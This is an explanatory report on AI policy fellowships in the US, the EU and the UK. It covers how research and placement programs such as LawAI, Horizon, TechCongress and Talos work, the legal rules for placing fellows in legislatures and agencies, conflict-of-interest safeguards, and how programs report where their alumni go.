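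It is still unclear whether the president can make companies submit their models for vetting. A 2026 article in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, fairly quickly dismissed two other statutes as a basis for this power and said the answer was hard to assess until the administration explained its view of the law. For now, Executive Order 14409 provides only for voluntary government review before release, but a draft bill in the House would require some transparency, according to ML Strategies. A fellow who drafts a good clause could send it to the bill's sponsors.

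### Where legal research appears

Law review articles take a long time to publish. In August 2025, LawAI announced *Unbundling AI Openness*, a paper by affiliated researchers on which parts of an AI system to make public, but the *Wisconsin Law Review* was not due to publish it until 2026. Student editors at American law reviews choose most articles in late winter or late summer. A fellow who finishes the fellowship on August 20 with a polished draft can submit it immediately, but one who needs another two months may have to wait until February.

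Congress can move much faster than law reviews publish. On November 20, 2025, Republicans tried to add a provision overriding state AI laws to a must-pass defense bill. LawAI's *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws* (2025), which examines a key phrase in the debate, was last updated at 4:19 p.m. on December 11. A law review article on the proposal would have come out long after the vote. But the paper also warns that courts may need years to settle what "generally applicable" means, so a judge could still use a law review article on that question in 2028.

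Law reviews therefore suit questions that will outlast a particular bill. The 2024 survey of existing powers shows how long such work can stay useful. It ranked export controls just below the Defense Production Act and predicted that the government would soon find new uses for them. In the summer of 2026, the government applied them to two of Anthropic's models, and the company had to disable access for nearly three weeks (Lee, Ramsden and Loring, 2026, *Your AI Vendor's Export License Just Became a National Security Liability*). Authors can also post a draft online, so that officials can read it long before a journal prints it.

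A statutory commentary explains a law provision by provision for readers who have to apply it. LawAI published *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* in April 2026, four months before the AI Office could start enforcing the EU's general-purpose AI rules. At least one 2025 summer fellow seems to have worked on the commentary, since they credited its review process with improving their reasoning and writing. Contributing to a commentary may be a better summer project than writing a full article, because the editors have already chosen the question and format.

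Comments on drafts and model clauses are due on someone else's schedule. LawAI commented on a California working group's draft report in April 2025, and the final version came out that June. More recently, an executive order directed California officials to recommend changes to SB 53. LawAI proposed that companies report any theft of an unreleased model's weights (the numbers that make it work), even if nobody is hurt. A fellow who spends all summer perfecting a proposal like this may miss the chance to influence the officials' recommendations.

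Litigation has strict deadlines too. In 2026, a federal appeals court ruled that the Department of War could exclude Anthropic from some of its supply chain because of the limits the company places on the use of its models. The ruling relied on a broad dictionary definition of "manipulate". While Anthropic was seeking a rehearing, LawAI published an article arguing that Congress meant hostile or secret tampering. The article traced the law's wording to an earlier House bill about "a malicious actor", though Congress changed those words to "any person" in the final law. To put such an argument directly before the judges, a fellow would have to help write a brief and file it on time, because an article reaches the judges only if they or one of the parties happen to find it.

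### Uses of fellows' work, and their careers

Evidence that fellows have changed the law is very limited. Frazier helped draft several pieces of legislation and contributed to comments on regulations, but his LawAI profile doesn't list them or indicate whether any became law. Julius Hattingh, a 2025 fellow, wrote a Lawfare article on how new AI transparency rules conflict with trade secrets. Shefali Agrawal, the 2025 ERA fellow who studied how the US government could quickly bring in AI security experts, co-wrote a LawAI report on that subject with Jumper and five others. The annual report doesn't identify any official who used either publication.

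LawAI's stronger claims of influence are about its permanent staff. Its director, Christoph Winter, advised the AI Office on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and its US team briefed congressional staff on a proposed ban on state AI laws. LawAI was satisfied with the final California report, but that doesn't show its comments changed the text. Fellows may have done research for some of this work, but outsiders can't tell unless LawAI credits them by name. No public record links a fellow's research to a specific bill, rule or court decision.

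According to LawAI, former summer fellows have gone to the US Department of Commerce, the European AI Office, the UK's AI Security Institute, AI companies, universities and think tanks. LawAI does not say how many went to each. One former summer fellow was due to join the European AI Office in 2026. Four LawAI research scholars had also joined or accepted offers there, but research scholars are staff rather than summer fellows.

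Two of the three alumni featured in the annual report, Jumper and Madalina Nicolai, now work for LawAI. The third, Thompson, is an assistant professor of economics at the University of Mississippi. LawAI presents the fellowship as a possible route to a job there, and it planned to increase its staff by half in 2026, so this route is realistic for some fellows. There is little evidence here of how much the fellowship helps someone who wants to work for a regulator.

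### Fellowships for future professors and practicing lawyers

People who want to become law professors in the US often spend a year or more as fellows at a law school, where they write articles before applying for permanent posts. Columbia Law School lists former academic fellows who now teach at Georgetown, Boston College and other law schools. The school calls this list a selection, so the list can't show how many fellows failed to get such a job.

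LawAI recently created an alternative for people who study the law of transformative AI. According to LawAI, its two-year Academic Fellowship pays $130,000 a year and requires no teaching. This leaves fellows time to write, which is valuable because law faculties judge candidates largely by their articles. Fellows also have an academic mentor, practice job interviews and can hire seasonal fellows as research assistants. Those who want teaching experience may have to arrange it themselves, and LawAI does not guarantee them a place.

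These fellows choose their own research questions, reach their own conclusions, and publish without LawAI's approval. But LawAI selects them partly for how well their interests match its own, so it may influence the field more by choosing fellows than by anything it does afterwards. Applications for the first group closed in July 2026, so it will be several years before anyone knows how many became professors.

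A law firm can be a better place for someone who wants to practice law. ZwillGen invites lawyers interested in privacy, AI and cybersecurity to apply for its 2027–28 fellowship (*Fellows*). Fellows work alongside the firm's attorneys on real cases. They learn how companies respond to a regulator's demands, which would be useful in a later job at an agency. But they work for clients and have less freedom to propose what the law should be.

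## Placing fellows in Congress and federal agencies

Placement fellows work inside government, unlike research fellows and law-firm fellows, who deal with it from the outside. After being selected, a placement fellow still has to find an office that wants them, and the office needs a legal way to use someone paid by another organization. Federal agencies and Congress have separate rules for this, although both arrangements can look like a nonprofit lending the government a member of staff.

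### Matching at Horizon

Horizon's applicants choose between three tracks: the executive branch, Congress and think tanks. All fellows take the same training before matching begins. According to Binghamton University, fellows decide which host organizations to approach, and Horizon introduces them, comments on their applications and prepares them for interviews. In the matching talks, fellows explain what they want to work on and hosts explain what they need. Most fellows get several offers and pick one.

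An engineer on the Congress track, for example, might talk to the Senate Commerce Committee, which has hosted Horizon fellows, and to a few members' offices. She should probably ask each who would supervise her and how many subjects she would cover. A famous committee with no clear task for her may be a worse choice than a new member's office that needs help with an AI bill by the fall.

Horizon starts paying fellows when their placements begin. A standard fellow gets a $130,000 salary, $17,000 in place of benefits and $3,000 for professional development, so each one costs Horizon at least $150,000 a year. The host supervises and directs the work. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the fellow and the host choose the subject, and that early fellows had covered topics including auditing AI tools for equity and biotech research in Russia.

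Fellows can apply to renew for a second term, which they can spend at a different placement. Zwetsloot said that someone could spend a year at a think tank and then move to Congress or an agency, or do the reverse. Starting at a think tank suits a fellow who wants to learn the subject before working for a busy office. Fellows who chose the wrong placement can also use the second term to switch, although they may have to wait a year.

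Horizon Institute for Public Service's job advertisement *Senior Program Associate* reports more than 80 fellows placed since 2022 and another 35 in 2026, the largest cohort so far. It gives a placement rate of 100%, meaning every accepted fellow found a host. The call for 2027 gives the rate as "nearly 100%". One unmatched fellow out of 115 would explain the difference. Either rate is impressive, but hosts get a full-time worker for free, and Horizon presumably selects people it expects to place. The rate also doesn't show whether fellows got the kind of work they wanted.

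### TechCongress's class of 2026

TechCongress is modeled on the Robert Wood Johnson health fellowships. In both programs, fellows join an office and do its work rather than advise it from a university or company. Travis Moore, the founder of TechCongress, told Roll Call that technology expertise "needs to live in-house".

TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* lists 15 fellows for 2026, seven of them senior. Five serve with senators, five with House members and five with House committees. Roll Call counted 16 fellows, so one may have dropped out or started elsewhere.

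| Host | Fellows | Examples of their work |
|---|---|---|
| Senator's office | 5 | Data privacy and cybersecurity for Ron Wyden; AI for national security for Eric Schmitt |
| House member's office | 5 | Electricity transmission and data centers for Julie Fedorchak; privacy for Lori Trahan |
| House committee | 5 | Export controls and chips at Foreign Affairs; AI and federal technology at Oversight |

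Nine of the 15 fellows have AI in their job descriptions. The rest work on related subjects such as privacy, chips or energy, except for La Chiara Landrum, who is helping the House Appropriations Committee modernize how it tracks its proceedings.

Some placements cover many more subjects than others. Alexander Koch works on export controls and semiconductors for the Foreign Affairs Committee. Stephen Duraiswamy, in the office of Representative Matt Van Epps, covers science, space, cybersecurity, energy, the environment, financial services, trade and education. Members' offices are small and each person has to handle several subjects, so a fellow who wants to use one technical specialty will often be better off on a committee.

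TechCongress's list shows where fellows went but not how they and the offices chose each other. Houed's surprise at landing in the Speaker's office suggests that a fellow's stated interests alone don't determine the placement. In an older program run by the American Political Science Association (APSA), fellows choose their own offices and, unlike Horizon's fellows, begin looking after the fellowship has started. According to APSA's *Congressional Fellowship Placements*, the fellowship year starts in November, and fellows agree not to search until they have finished a training session on finding a host. That rule probably stops well-connected fellows from taking the best offices before the others have begun.

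### How an agency borrows someone

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets federal agencies take staff on temporary assignment from state and local governments, universities and certain other organizations. The Commerce Department could, for example, borrow a chip engineer from an eligible nonprofit for a year.

The nonprofit must qualify first. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Temporary Assignments Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA)* (2006), one of its principal functions must be to offer services such as advice, research or education to governments, or to universities concerned with public management. It sends Commerce its articles of incorporation, bylaws and proof of nonprofit status, and Commerce decides whether it qualifies. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring policy, does not have to approve the assignment. Once one agency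 certifies a nonprofit, others can accept the certification or ask for the documents again, according to OPM's *Intergovernment Personnel Act*.

The engineer must also have worked for the nonprofit for at least 90 days in a career position. She, the nonprofit and Commerce then sign an agreement that covers her duties, her supervisor, the goals of the assignment and who pays for what. It should guarantee that she can return to her old job or a comparable one.

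The Commerce Department can bring in a fellow from a nonprofit by appointment or by detail. An appointed fellow gets a federal salary and counts as a federal employee for most purposes, apart from some retirement and insurance rules. A detailed fellow stays on the nonprofit's payroll, and the department may reimburse all, some or none of the cost. The U.S. Code's *Assignments to and from States* sets out these options for state and local employees and extends them to staff from other eligible organizations.

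A detail can cost the agency money. If a nonprofit pays an engineer detailed to the Commerce Department $130,000 and the federal rate for her duties is $140,000, the law requires Commerce to pay her the $10,000 difference.

The assignment can last up to two years, and Commerce can extend it by two more. Commerce or the nonprofit can end it at any time, with 30 days' notice where possible, and it ends automatically if she stops working for the nonprofit. At Commerce, she can lead a project and assign tasks, but she can't rate or discipline federal employees. That limit would matter to Horizon's senior fellows, who may lead whole areas of work.

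### An awkward fit for fellowships

The Act suits an established expert on loan better than a newcomer. OPM tells agencies that managers should initiate assignments to benefit both organizations, and that an employee's personal wishes are not a good reason for one. It also says that agencies should not use the program to help people change careers or offer permanent jobs to people on assignment. A fellowship meant to start careers in public service fits poorly with that guidance.

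Horizon fellows would also have difficulty meeting the practical requirements. Horizon begins paying fellows when their placements start, so they cannot complete the required 90 days of employment beforehand. A one-year fellow may not hold a "career position" at Horizon, and has no previous job there to return to. A university researcher whose employer keeps paying her would meet these conditions much more easily.

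Horizon's call does not specify the legal authority its agency fellows use. If it is the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, Horizon may have to employ fellows for three months first or work through another organization that already employs them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Flexible Hiring Options for Federal Managers* (2023) describes another route into agencies, the Schedule A(r) fellowship, which is a time-limited federal appointment outside the usual competitive hiring process. But agencies normally pay the people they appoint, and Horizon says it pays its fellows itself. Applicants should ask which authority an agency plans to use, because it affects their benefits, ethical duties and perhaps their chances of staying.

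### Fellows in the House and Senate

The regulations for the Intergovernmental Personnel Act list the parts of the legislative branch that may use it, including the Library of Congress and the Congressional Budget Office. The list does not include the offices of members or committees, so the Act does not cover TechCongress's placement of fellows in senators' offices. Member and committee offices follow the ethics rules of their own chamber.

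A House office may accept temporary help from an intern paid by an outside organization if the internship program mainly benefits the intern's education. It may also accept a fellow whose employer keeps paying them during a mid-career education program. The House Ethics Committee wants these programs to be run by organizations that have no ties to a congressional office and are willing to confirm their sponsorship in writing. Members and their staff may not raise or hand out money for programs that place people in their own offices. Without that ban, a company could pay for a member's extra staff and expect something in return.

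These categories fit some fellows better than others. A scientist whose university continues her salary for a year is clearly a mid-career fellow. A software engineer who quits a startup and lives on a TechCongress stipend has no such employer, so the House has to treat TechCongress as the employer or rely on the program's educational purpose. TechCongress has placed people in House offices for a decade, which suggests this has not been a serious obstacle.

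Fellows whom the House doesn't pay are not House employees, and the House Ethics Committee only recommends that offices make them follow all House rules. Senate Rule 41 is stricter. Anyone from outside government who works full-time for a Senate office for more than 90 days in a year must agree in writing to follow the Senate's code of conduct, and their supervisor must report who is paying them and how much. TechCongress's fellows stay for about ten months or longer, so those working for senators would come under this rule.

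A think tank placement needs none of this, because a private organization can accept help from another nonprofit by contract.

### Conflicts of interest and disclosure

Someone on assignment to an agency has much the same ethical duties as a federal employee, even if the agency pays them nothing. The main ones are to:

- stay out of any matter in which the fellow, their immediate family, a partner or their home organization has a financial interest;
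- take no money from outside the government for doing the government's work, with an exception for the home organization's normal pay;
- avoid acting as an agent or attorney for anyone else in matters that affect the government;
- keep confidential information secret;
- avoid soliciting political contributions, and never pressure anyone to give;
- avoid lobbying with money that Congress has appropriated;
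- account for public money and property;
- follow the limits on representing others before the government after leaving.

The exception for normal pay follows from the Act itself, which allows an agency to accept someone on detail without reimbursing the employer. A general ban on outside salaries would make little sense for such arrangements. That reasoning would not extend to a bonus from an AI company for the fellow's work at Commerce.

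The Ethics in Government Act also applies, and can require people in senior or sensitive posts to report their income, investments and outside positions. The assignment agreement must cover the conflict-of-interest laws, and the agency must tell the fellow which federal laws apply.

The rule on financial interests extends to those of the nonprofit that employs a fellow, but not necessarily to those of its donors. A fellow could not help decide whether to give the nonprofit a grant, but might be free to help write a rule that affects an AI company in which one of the nonprofit's donors owns shares. Critics see arrangements like this as a route to influence.

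In Congress, the written sponsorship and the Senate's reports on pay show who funds a fellow, but not who funds the sponsor. An office could ask for a list of the program's main donors before accepting a fellow, then keep the fellow away from subjects in which one of those donors has an obvious stake.

### Two fellows at work

In 2020, Houed worked in the Speaker's office on a bill to expand broadband service in poorly served parts of the country. She also helped write an antitrust report there on digital markets. This was fairly close to the consumer protection work she had wanted, since antitrust law is supposed to protect customers from companies with too much power.

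The Speaker has a great deal of control over which bills reach the House floor, so the office deals with almost every subject. A technologist working on a broadband bill there might have to judge whether the coverage maps are reliable or what connection speed is good enough. She would also see which committee leaders had to agree before the bill could move. Houed later worked on AI policy and strategy at the Commerce Department and wrote a curriculum to help other technologists understand Congress.

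Lars Erik Schonander was already working in policy before his fellowship, at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that has also hosted Horizon fellows. He briefed congressional staff on technology, but told Roll Call that it "felt odd" to recommend policies without having worked on Capitol Hill.

He spent his year with the Senate Small Business Committee under Joni Ernst, who now chairs it. His main documented task was helping to write proposals to renew the Small Business Innovation Research program, which gives small companies federal money to turn research into products. Congress has to renew the program periodically and can change it each time. Staff might collect complaints from companies and agencies, decide which ones a change in the law could fix, draft the text, and find out what the other party would accept. A think tank researcher can do some of this work but rarely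 sees the negotiations.

Schonander said that he came away with a better sense of the problems members and their staff face, and that the fellowship had given him a passion more than a skill. Houed's account is also mostly about learning how Congress works. Both accounts are good evidence of the fellowship's value as training, but they offer less evidence of what the offices gained. The managers who supervised Houed and Schonander would know more about that. Both alumni also speak well of the program, and a fellow who had spent the year answering letters might have given Roll Call a less favorable account.

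### The Career Accelerator

Horizon's nine-month Career Accelerator is for people who need a smaller step into policy than a full placement. Participants, who may be seeking an internship, a job or a graduate program, get mentoring, help with applications and introductions to hiring managers. According to the La Follette School, Horizon sends those who mainly want a one- or two-year placement to its fellowship instead.

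Participants can also apply for grants of up to $100,000. The limit for the first cohort was $50,000, according to Horizon Institute for Public Service's *Horizon Career Accelerator 2025*. Grants can cover an unpaid or badly paid policy role, a course or conference, or a move to Washington for a particular opportunity. The 2025 call also included independent study. Applicants write a proposal of up to about 1,000 words and don't need to have an offer already. Horizon decides based on how much it thinks the money would help the applicant's policy career.

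A student offered an unpaid internship in Congress may turn it down if she has to pay rent in Washington for three months, and the place may go to someone whose parents can help. A grant of a few thousand dollars could let her accept. But if she works for a House member, the arrangement presumably has to meet the House's conditions for interns with outside funding, and her office should ask Horizon to confirm its sponsorship in writing.

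The Horizon Institute for Public Service says it planned for about 150 applications and 15 participants in its first round, but received almost 350 applications and accepted 28 people. That is an acceptance rate of about 8%, far above the rates at GovAI and IAPS. Horizon approved more than 15 grants for the first cohort alone and committed about $400,000 across the first two cohorts, so the average grant was at most $25,000. It wants to give out at least $1 million a year.

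The program's main aim is to get as many participants as possible into AI policy work. Horizon's job advertisement gives figures for applications, participants and grants, but not for how many people found a policy job. That number would also need a comparison, because people motivated enough to apply and skilled enough to get in might have found work anyway. Horizon has deferred some strong candidates for lack of space, and it could use them as a comparison by asking a year later what they were doing.

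### Where placements go wrong

Security clearances can delay fellows' work in the executive branch. In the call for its AI Rapid Response Fellowship, Horizon says that several possible hosts require a clearance and that having held one before "significantly accelerates onboarding", but it gives no average waiting time (reposted in Ogar, 2026, *Horizon Institute for Public Service AI Rapid Response Fellowship 2026 (Funded)*). If a clearance took four months of a 12-month term, the fellow would lose a third of the year or spend it on unclassified work. Starting the paperwork as soon as the fellow and the host agree would help, as would a second term.

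The Rapid Response Fellowship avoids the problem partly by taking only US citizens and preferring those who have held a clearance. It pays $170,000 to $200,000 or more, and senior fellows start at $250,000. Such pay makes sense for a program that needs experts quickly, but some of them may well leave when the money ends, as Zwetsloot warned about generous salaries.

Poor matches are harder to detect, because a fellow counts as a success in the placement rate once a host accepts them, whatever happens afterwards. Houed's unexpected office worked out well, but a specialist in AI security who ends up covering farm subsidies might learn a lot about Congress and still use little of what she knows. Because the host doesn't pay the fellow, it also loses little if the match is bad, so it has less reason to plan the job carefully than it would for a new employee.

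The same incentive can leave fellows with routine work. All congressional staff do some of it, and a fellow who refuses to take notes or answer constituents' letters will be unpopular. Routine work becomes a problem when it fills the week. Job descriptions can be misleading, though. Landrum's work on tracking committee proceedings may sound administrative, but it could improve how the whole committee operates.

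A written plan gives fellows some protection against having nothing useful to do. An agreement under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act should state the goals of the assignment and how the parties will achieve them, so a fellow in that position can point to it. The House asks for written proof of sponsorship, which doesn't address this problem, but a congressional fellow could ask for a one-page description of the job before accepting and talk to someone who has worked for the same supervisor.

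Programs have more power over host offices than individual fellows do, because they can stop introducing candidates to an office that made poor use of its last fellow. But a program that advertises a 100% placement rate has a reason to keep weak hosts on its list. Horizon and TechCongress could make this problem easier to judge by publishing how many fellows leave early, change hosts or would recommend their office to the next cohort.

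## Placing fellows in governments outside the United States

TechCongress can place fellows throughout Congress because every member and committee has its own policy staff. Few parliaments work this way. In Britain, the government introduces most of the bills that become law, and permanent civil servants do most of the work on them. Ordinary members of Parliament have a few assistants each, who spend much of their time on constituents' problems. A technologist in such an office would learn a lot about politics but see little of how an AI bill is developed. To see that, the fellow would need a place in a government department, and departments have their own rules about who can work there.

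### Ways into the EU institutions

The European Commission, which proposes EU laws and helps enforce them, recruits its permanent officials mainly through competitions. Candidates who pass go on a list that departments can hire from, and they may wait a long time for an offer. For newcomers, the 2023 guide *Resources & opportunities for careers in European AI Policy* suggests the Commission's paid five-month traineeship, assistants' jobs in the European Parliament and junior posts at think tanks.

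The Commission also borrows staff, known as seconded national experts. Their initial terms last six months to two years, usually with a limit of four years in total, and their employers keep paying their salaries. This resembles a detail to a US agency, but the Commission is stricter about the employer. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 12.11.2008 laying down rules on the secondment* (2008) normally requires experts to come from a public administration or an intergovernmental organization, so that private interests do not compromise the Commission's independence. The Commission can make case-by-case exceptions for other public-sector bodies and for independent universities or research organizations that do not distribute profits. The European Commission kept this requirement when it changed the rules in 2010, and the Council of the European Union (2015), where national governments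 meet, adopted a similar one. The Commission still recruits these experts, and its *Vacancy Notice for a Post of Seconded National Expert* (2026) advertised a two-year post in Brussels.

A fellowship nonprofit would find this route very hard to use, for example to send a recent graduate to the Commission's AI Office. The nonprofit fails the normal employer test because it is a private body. The commissioner responsible for staff can waive the test in exceptional cases, but a program could hardly rely on that for every cohort. The graduate would also need three years of relevant experience and 12 months of prior employment with the nonprofit, and a member state's mission in Brussels would have to forward the application.

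### The Talos Fellowship

Europe's main AI policy fellowship places people mostly at think tanks. It began in 2022 as the EU Tech Policy Fellowship, run by the charity Training for Good. According to Training for Good's *Announcing the EU Tech Policy Fellowship*, the first edition had a six-week study group, a week in Brussels and, for some fellows, about three months with a host. The charity later split into Tarbell and Talos Network, which now runs the fellowship (Conrad, *Talos Network needs your support in 2025*).

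The format has since grown longer. For spring 2026, Talos Network scheduled an online course from January 28 to March 18, a week in Brussels with speakers, role-playing workshops and networking, and placements from April to October. Fellows do weekly readings and write a policy brief for publication. The course starts with the risks of advanced AI, then covers regulation, Europe's wider digital laws, industrial strategy, national security and international organizations. It ends with the economy, including jobs and the concentration of economic power. The course covers a wider range of topics than some student-group courses, though it doesn't devote a week to either bias or privacy.

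Applicants to the Talos fellowship fill in a form, then do a 90-minute test task and a half-hour automated interview, and finally talk to Talos staff. A host may interview them too. Fellows who cannot find a host move to a training track without a placement. Talos strongly prefers EU citizens because many of the most important jobs in the EU institutions are closed to everyone else.

Applications to the Talos Fellowship rose from 32 in 2022 to nearly 1,000 for spring 2025, according to Talos Network. Mason-Williams's *My Experience as a Talos Fellow* describes a spring 2025 cohort of 20. Together, these figures would imply an acceptance rate of about 2%, although Mason-Williams recalls thousands of applicants. Talos now trains about 50 people a year. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank that hosts fellows, took three in October 2025, according to its *Welcoming the October 2025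 intake of Talos Fellows*. One of them, Thomas van Damme, had studied resilience to misinformation and joined to work on AI scenarios.

Talos Network's last published stipend for early-career fellows, from its 2024 call, was €2,000 a month. In November 2025, Talos told donors that €20,000 would fund a six-month placement. That is €8,000 more than six months at the 2024 rate, so either pay has risen or the rest covers taxes and other costs. Even so, a Talos placement costs much less than a year at Horizon, which costs at least $150,000.

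Talos reported in the same appeal that 58 of 83 alumni, or 70%, had moved into roles that directly contribute to advanced AI policy and safety. Its target for 2030 is a lower rate of 50%, or 200 such moves from 400 graduates. Talos had 66 graduates in late 2024 and about 20 more in spring 2025, so the 83 probably exclude the most recent fellows, which is fair because they had barely finished. The 58 include moves to think tanks as well as public bodies. Talos says alumni work at the EU AI Office, the UK's AI Security Institute and national parliaments, among other places, but doesn't give a number for any of them.

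Talos also cites a 2025 survey by 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit with roots in effective altruism, that ranked Talos as the second-best source of AI policy talent in the world. The survey covered the hiring needs of AI safety organizations, so it is decent evidence that those employers like the people Talos sends them, but it doesn't show that the fellowship made them better candidates. One reader of the appeal asked whether Talos fellows do more to reduce the risk from AI than the people who would otherwise have got the jobs. Training for Good had planned an external review of the fellowship's effect on careers for October 2023, according to Charity Entrepreneurship's *Training for Good*, but the 2025 appeal does not cite one.

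### The problem of a single American donor

Open Philanthropy has provided most of the money. It recommended $461,069 for Talos's predecessor (*Training for Good operating costs and EU Tech Policy Fellowship*) and later $662,378 for Talos (*Talos Network general support*). Talos now thinks this dependence is probably the biggest obstacle to new kinds of placement. Some governments and think tanks are wary of fellows paid entirely by one US donor, and some have rules against accepting them. Talos asked other donors for €200,000, mainly to pay for placements in European government institutions.

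The Future of Life Institute's *Talos Network* (2026) records a grant of $129,000 to Talos. Talos also lists the institute, which campaigns for stricter control of advanced AI, as a host, so a fellow could work for one of the program's funders. The institute is American, which limits how much the grant will reassure Europeans.

Having more donors might well help Talos persuade a national ministry to take a fellow. It would not solve the problem at the Commission, where the secondment rules depend on the type of employer, because Talos would still be a private nonprofit however many donors it had.

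Talos may have more success with people who are already in government. *Top Artificial Intelligence Safety, Governance, Security, and Policy Fellowships Open for Applications* (Opportunities for Youth, 2026) describes Talos's new Policy Leaders Programme, which has two tracks. The first offers people with at least eight years of experience a 12-month placement in Brussels at €5,000 a month. The total is €60,000, although Talos had told donors that €50,000 would fund a senior placement. The second trains people with at least 12 years of experience who want to use what they learn in their current jobs. Officials on that track need no secondment, and no outside donor has to pay their salaries. The Brussels week for this year's group runs October 3 to 9.

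### Fellowships in the UK Parliament

Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) briefs members of both houses on research. It takes doctoral students as fellows for 13 weeks, usually full-time. According to POST, a fellow typically helps to write a POSTnote, a short, peer-reviewed report on emerging research. The fellow reads the literature, interviews people from universities, industry, government and charities, and revises the draft with a supervisor. Some fellows work for a select committee or one of the parliamentary libraries instead.

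POST chooses the topic, which is often new to the fellow, so a student of machine learning can't count on working on AI. Applicants submit a sample POSTnote as a work test, and POST says that writing it on an unfamiliar subject can show that they can work outside their field. Fellows must pass a counter-terrorism check, which usually takes six to twelve weeks, and must have lived in the UK for three of the previous five years.

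Outside bodies pay for these fellowships. The Royal Society of Chemistry is funding one place for its members in the 2026 round. Midlands Innovation, a group of universities, is offering £8,128.50 for the 13 weeks, according to POST. That is about a third less than GovAI pays for three months in London. The Nuffield Foundation funds up to five fellows a year. A cross-party committee of parliamentarians selects the research topics, but the foundation's staff help choose the fellows and shape their subjects to fit the foundation's priorities. This gives a donor some say over what Parliament reads about, though peer review makes it harder to slant the result.

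### AI specialists in British departments

The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) runs a fellowship that places mid- and late-career experts in its policy teams part-time for a year. DSIT planned to start its fourth cohort this autumn. In the previous round, applicants had to be on their own employer's payroll, according to DSIT (2025). They also needed a link to a partner body, such as the Royal Society or the trade association techUK, according to the UK government. Because techUK's members are technology companies, an employee of one could presumably advise the department that makes AI policy while still on the company's payroll. DSIT would then have to keep that person away from decisions that affect the company.

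UKRI, the UK's national research funder, has a larger program for academics. It offers 50 policy fellowships in 2026, each with a particular host, according to UKRI's *Sector transition*. UKRI covers 80% of the full cost, according to Dementia Researcher's *UKRI policy fellowships 2026*.

The UK prime minister's office offers engineers six to twelve months of work on public services and the government's use of AI. The government pays for everything, and applicants can reach an interview three weeks after a first call, according to Imperial College London's *Secondment Opportunities in No10 Downing Street for Research Staff*.

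Meta gave $1 million to the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for AI, for another program for engineers, in which fellows spend 12 months from January 2026 in a DSIT team that builds AI tools for government. The UK government's *UK's best AI engineers can apply now to build tech* suggested faster planning decisions and translation for national security as possible projects. Fellows join the Turing and work inside the department, according to The Alan Turing Institute's *Open Source AI Fellowship Call 2025*. Shan Luo, a robotics researcher, is one of the fellows, according to King's College London's *King's robotics and AI specialist helps government upgrade public services*.

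The government keeps ownership of what the fellows build, according to CMS's *UK deploys AI experts to upgrade public services and boost national security* (2026). But the announcement named Meta's own Llama among the open models the fellows would use, and Meta benefits if departments get used to its products. The risk would be greater if the fellows were writing rules for AI companies.

The AI Security Institute hires people directly. For example, its *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems* role had an August 2026 deadline. A GovAI fellow may work on a project the institute has submitted, which could help with a later application, but the fellow does that work at GovAI.

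### Programs for people in other regions

Abungu teaches a twelve-week seminar at ILINA, a program in Nairobi. Participants use the EU AI Act to practice reading legislation. That would be useful to a Kenyan official who deals with European rules, and probably more useful to someone applying to a think tank in London. It would not teach either of them how a bill gets through Kenya's parliament.

DISC, at Manchester Metropolitan University in Britain, runs a four-month online fellowship with the Centre for Digital Ethics and Policy. It takes fellows from Africa, Asia and South America, as well as Europe and North America, and doesn't require them to move. Fellows do their own research, on subjects such as the environmental costs of AI and Indigenous approaches to it, and write a joint policy report. A fellow in Brazil could offer that research to a Brazilian ministry, but would have to find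 contacts there.

The Black in AI Safety and Ethics Fellowship, a 13-week remote program, is more clearly a step towards other programs. According to Opportunities for Youth, its final projects can be applications for fellowships or grants. Many of the paid posts that come next are in London and Washington, so a remote course may lead people away from work in their own governments, even if nobody intends it to.

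### Who may pay someone inside a public body

| Public body | Who can pay | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | A public administration or intergovernmental organization; by exception, another public body, a university or a nonprofit research organization | 12 months with the employer beforehand, no outside instructions |
| UK Parliament (POST) | Foundations, universities, learned societies | Security checks; POST assigns the topic and supervises |
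| UK departments | Depends on the program: the government, the home employer, or an institute with a company's money | Set by each program |
| US agencies | The agency, or an eligible nonprofit, university, or state or local government | 90 days with the employer beforehand, federal ethics laws |
| US Congress | An outside program or the fellow's employer | House conditions on sponsors; Senate reports on pay |

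The Commission's test covers the employer but not the employer's donors. A university center funded entirely by one private grant could ask to second a researcher, and the Commission could agree, though a senior official would at least have to approve the case. In the US, an agency can accept a nonprofit that another agency has already certified, and the nonprofit can then use private donations to pay its staff on detail.

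Seconded experts may not take instructions from anyone outside the Commission, including the employer that pays them, and must declare their spouse's professional work. They must tell their head of unit before publishing anything about the EU's work. Only the Commission approves the results of their work.

A Talos fellow at a think tank has none of these duties and can openly press the AI Office to change a rule. The Commission's restrictions therefore keep most privately paid fellows away from its internal papers, but do little to limit what they can achieve from outside. Outside influence is also easier to check, because opponents can read and answer a think tank's published proposal, but not the advice a fellow gives inside a department.

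## Where alumni go and how programs count them

AI policy programs tend to publish high placement and retention rates, which measure the share of alumni who work in policy or public service after the fellowship. But the programs rarely explain whom they counted or when, and neither rate shows whether alumni would have had similar careers without the fellowship.

### Horizon's figures

Horizon's placement rate is 100% or close to it, but its retention rate is harder to interpret. Over 90% of alumni have moved into full-time policy or government roles after the fellowship, according to the 2027 call that Binghamton University reproduces. That figure includes think tank jobs, which may well make up a large part of it. Of the 15 fellows in the first class, ten went to think tanks, three to agencies and two to Congress, according to Open Philanthropy.

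Horizon also gives no date for the rate. An alumna who took a job at the State Department after her fellowship and left for a software company a year later would apparently still count as having moved into a government role. Horizon doesn't say how many alumni it counted or whether it heard from all of them.

The wording also varies. Horizon Institute for Public Service's *2026 Horizon Fellowship*, its 2025 call, gives the rate as more than 90% of "dozens of alumni". The institute's *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)* (2026), a January job advertisement, says only that a large majority stay in policy and public service careers. Both may be right, because staying in a career is a stricter test than moving into a job once.

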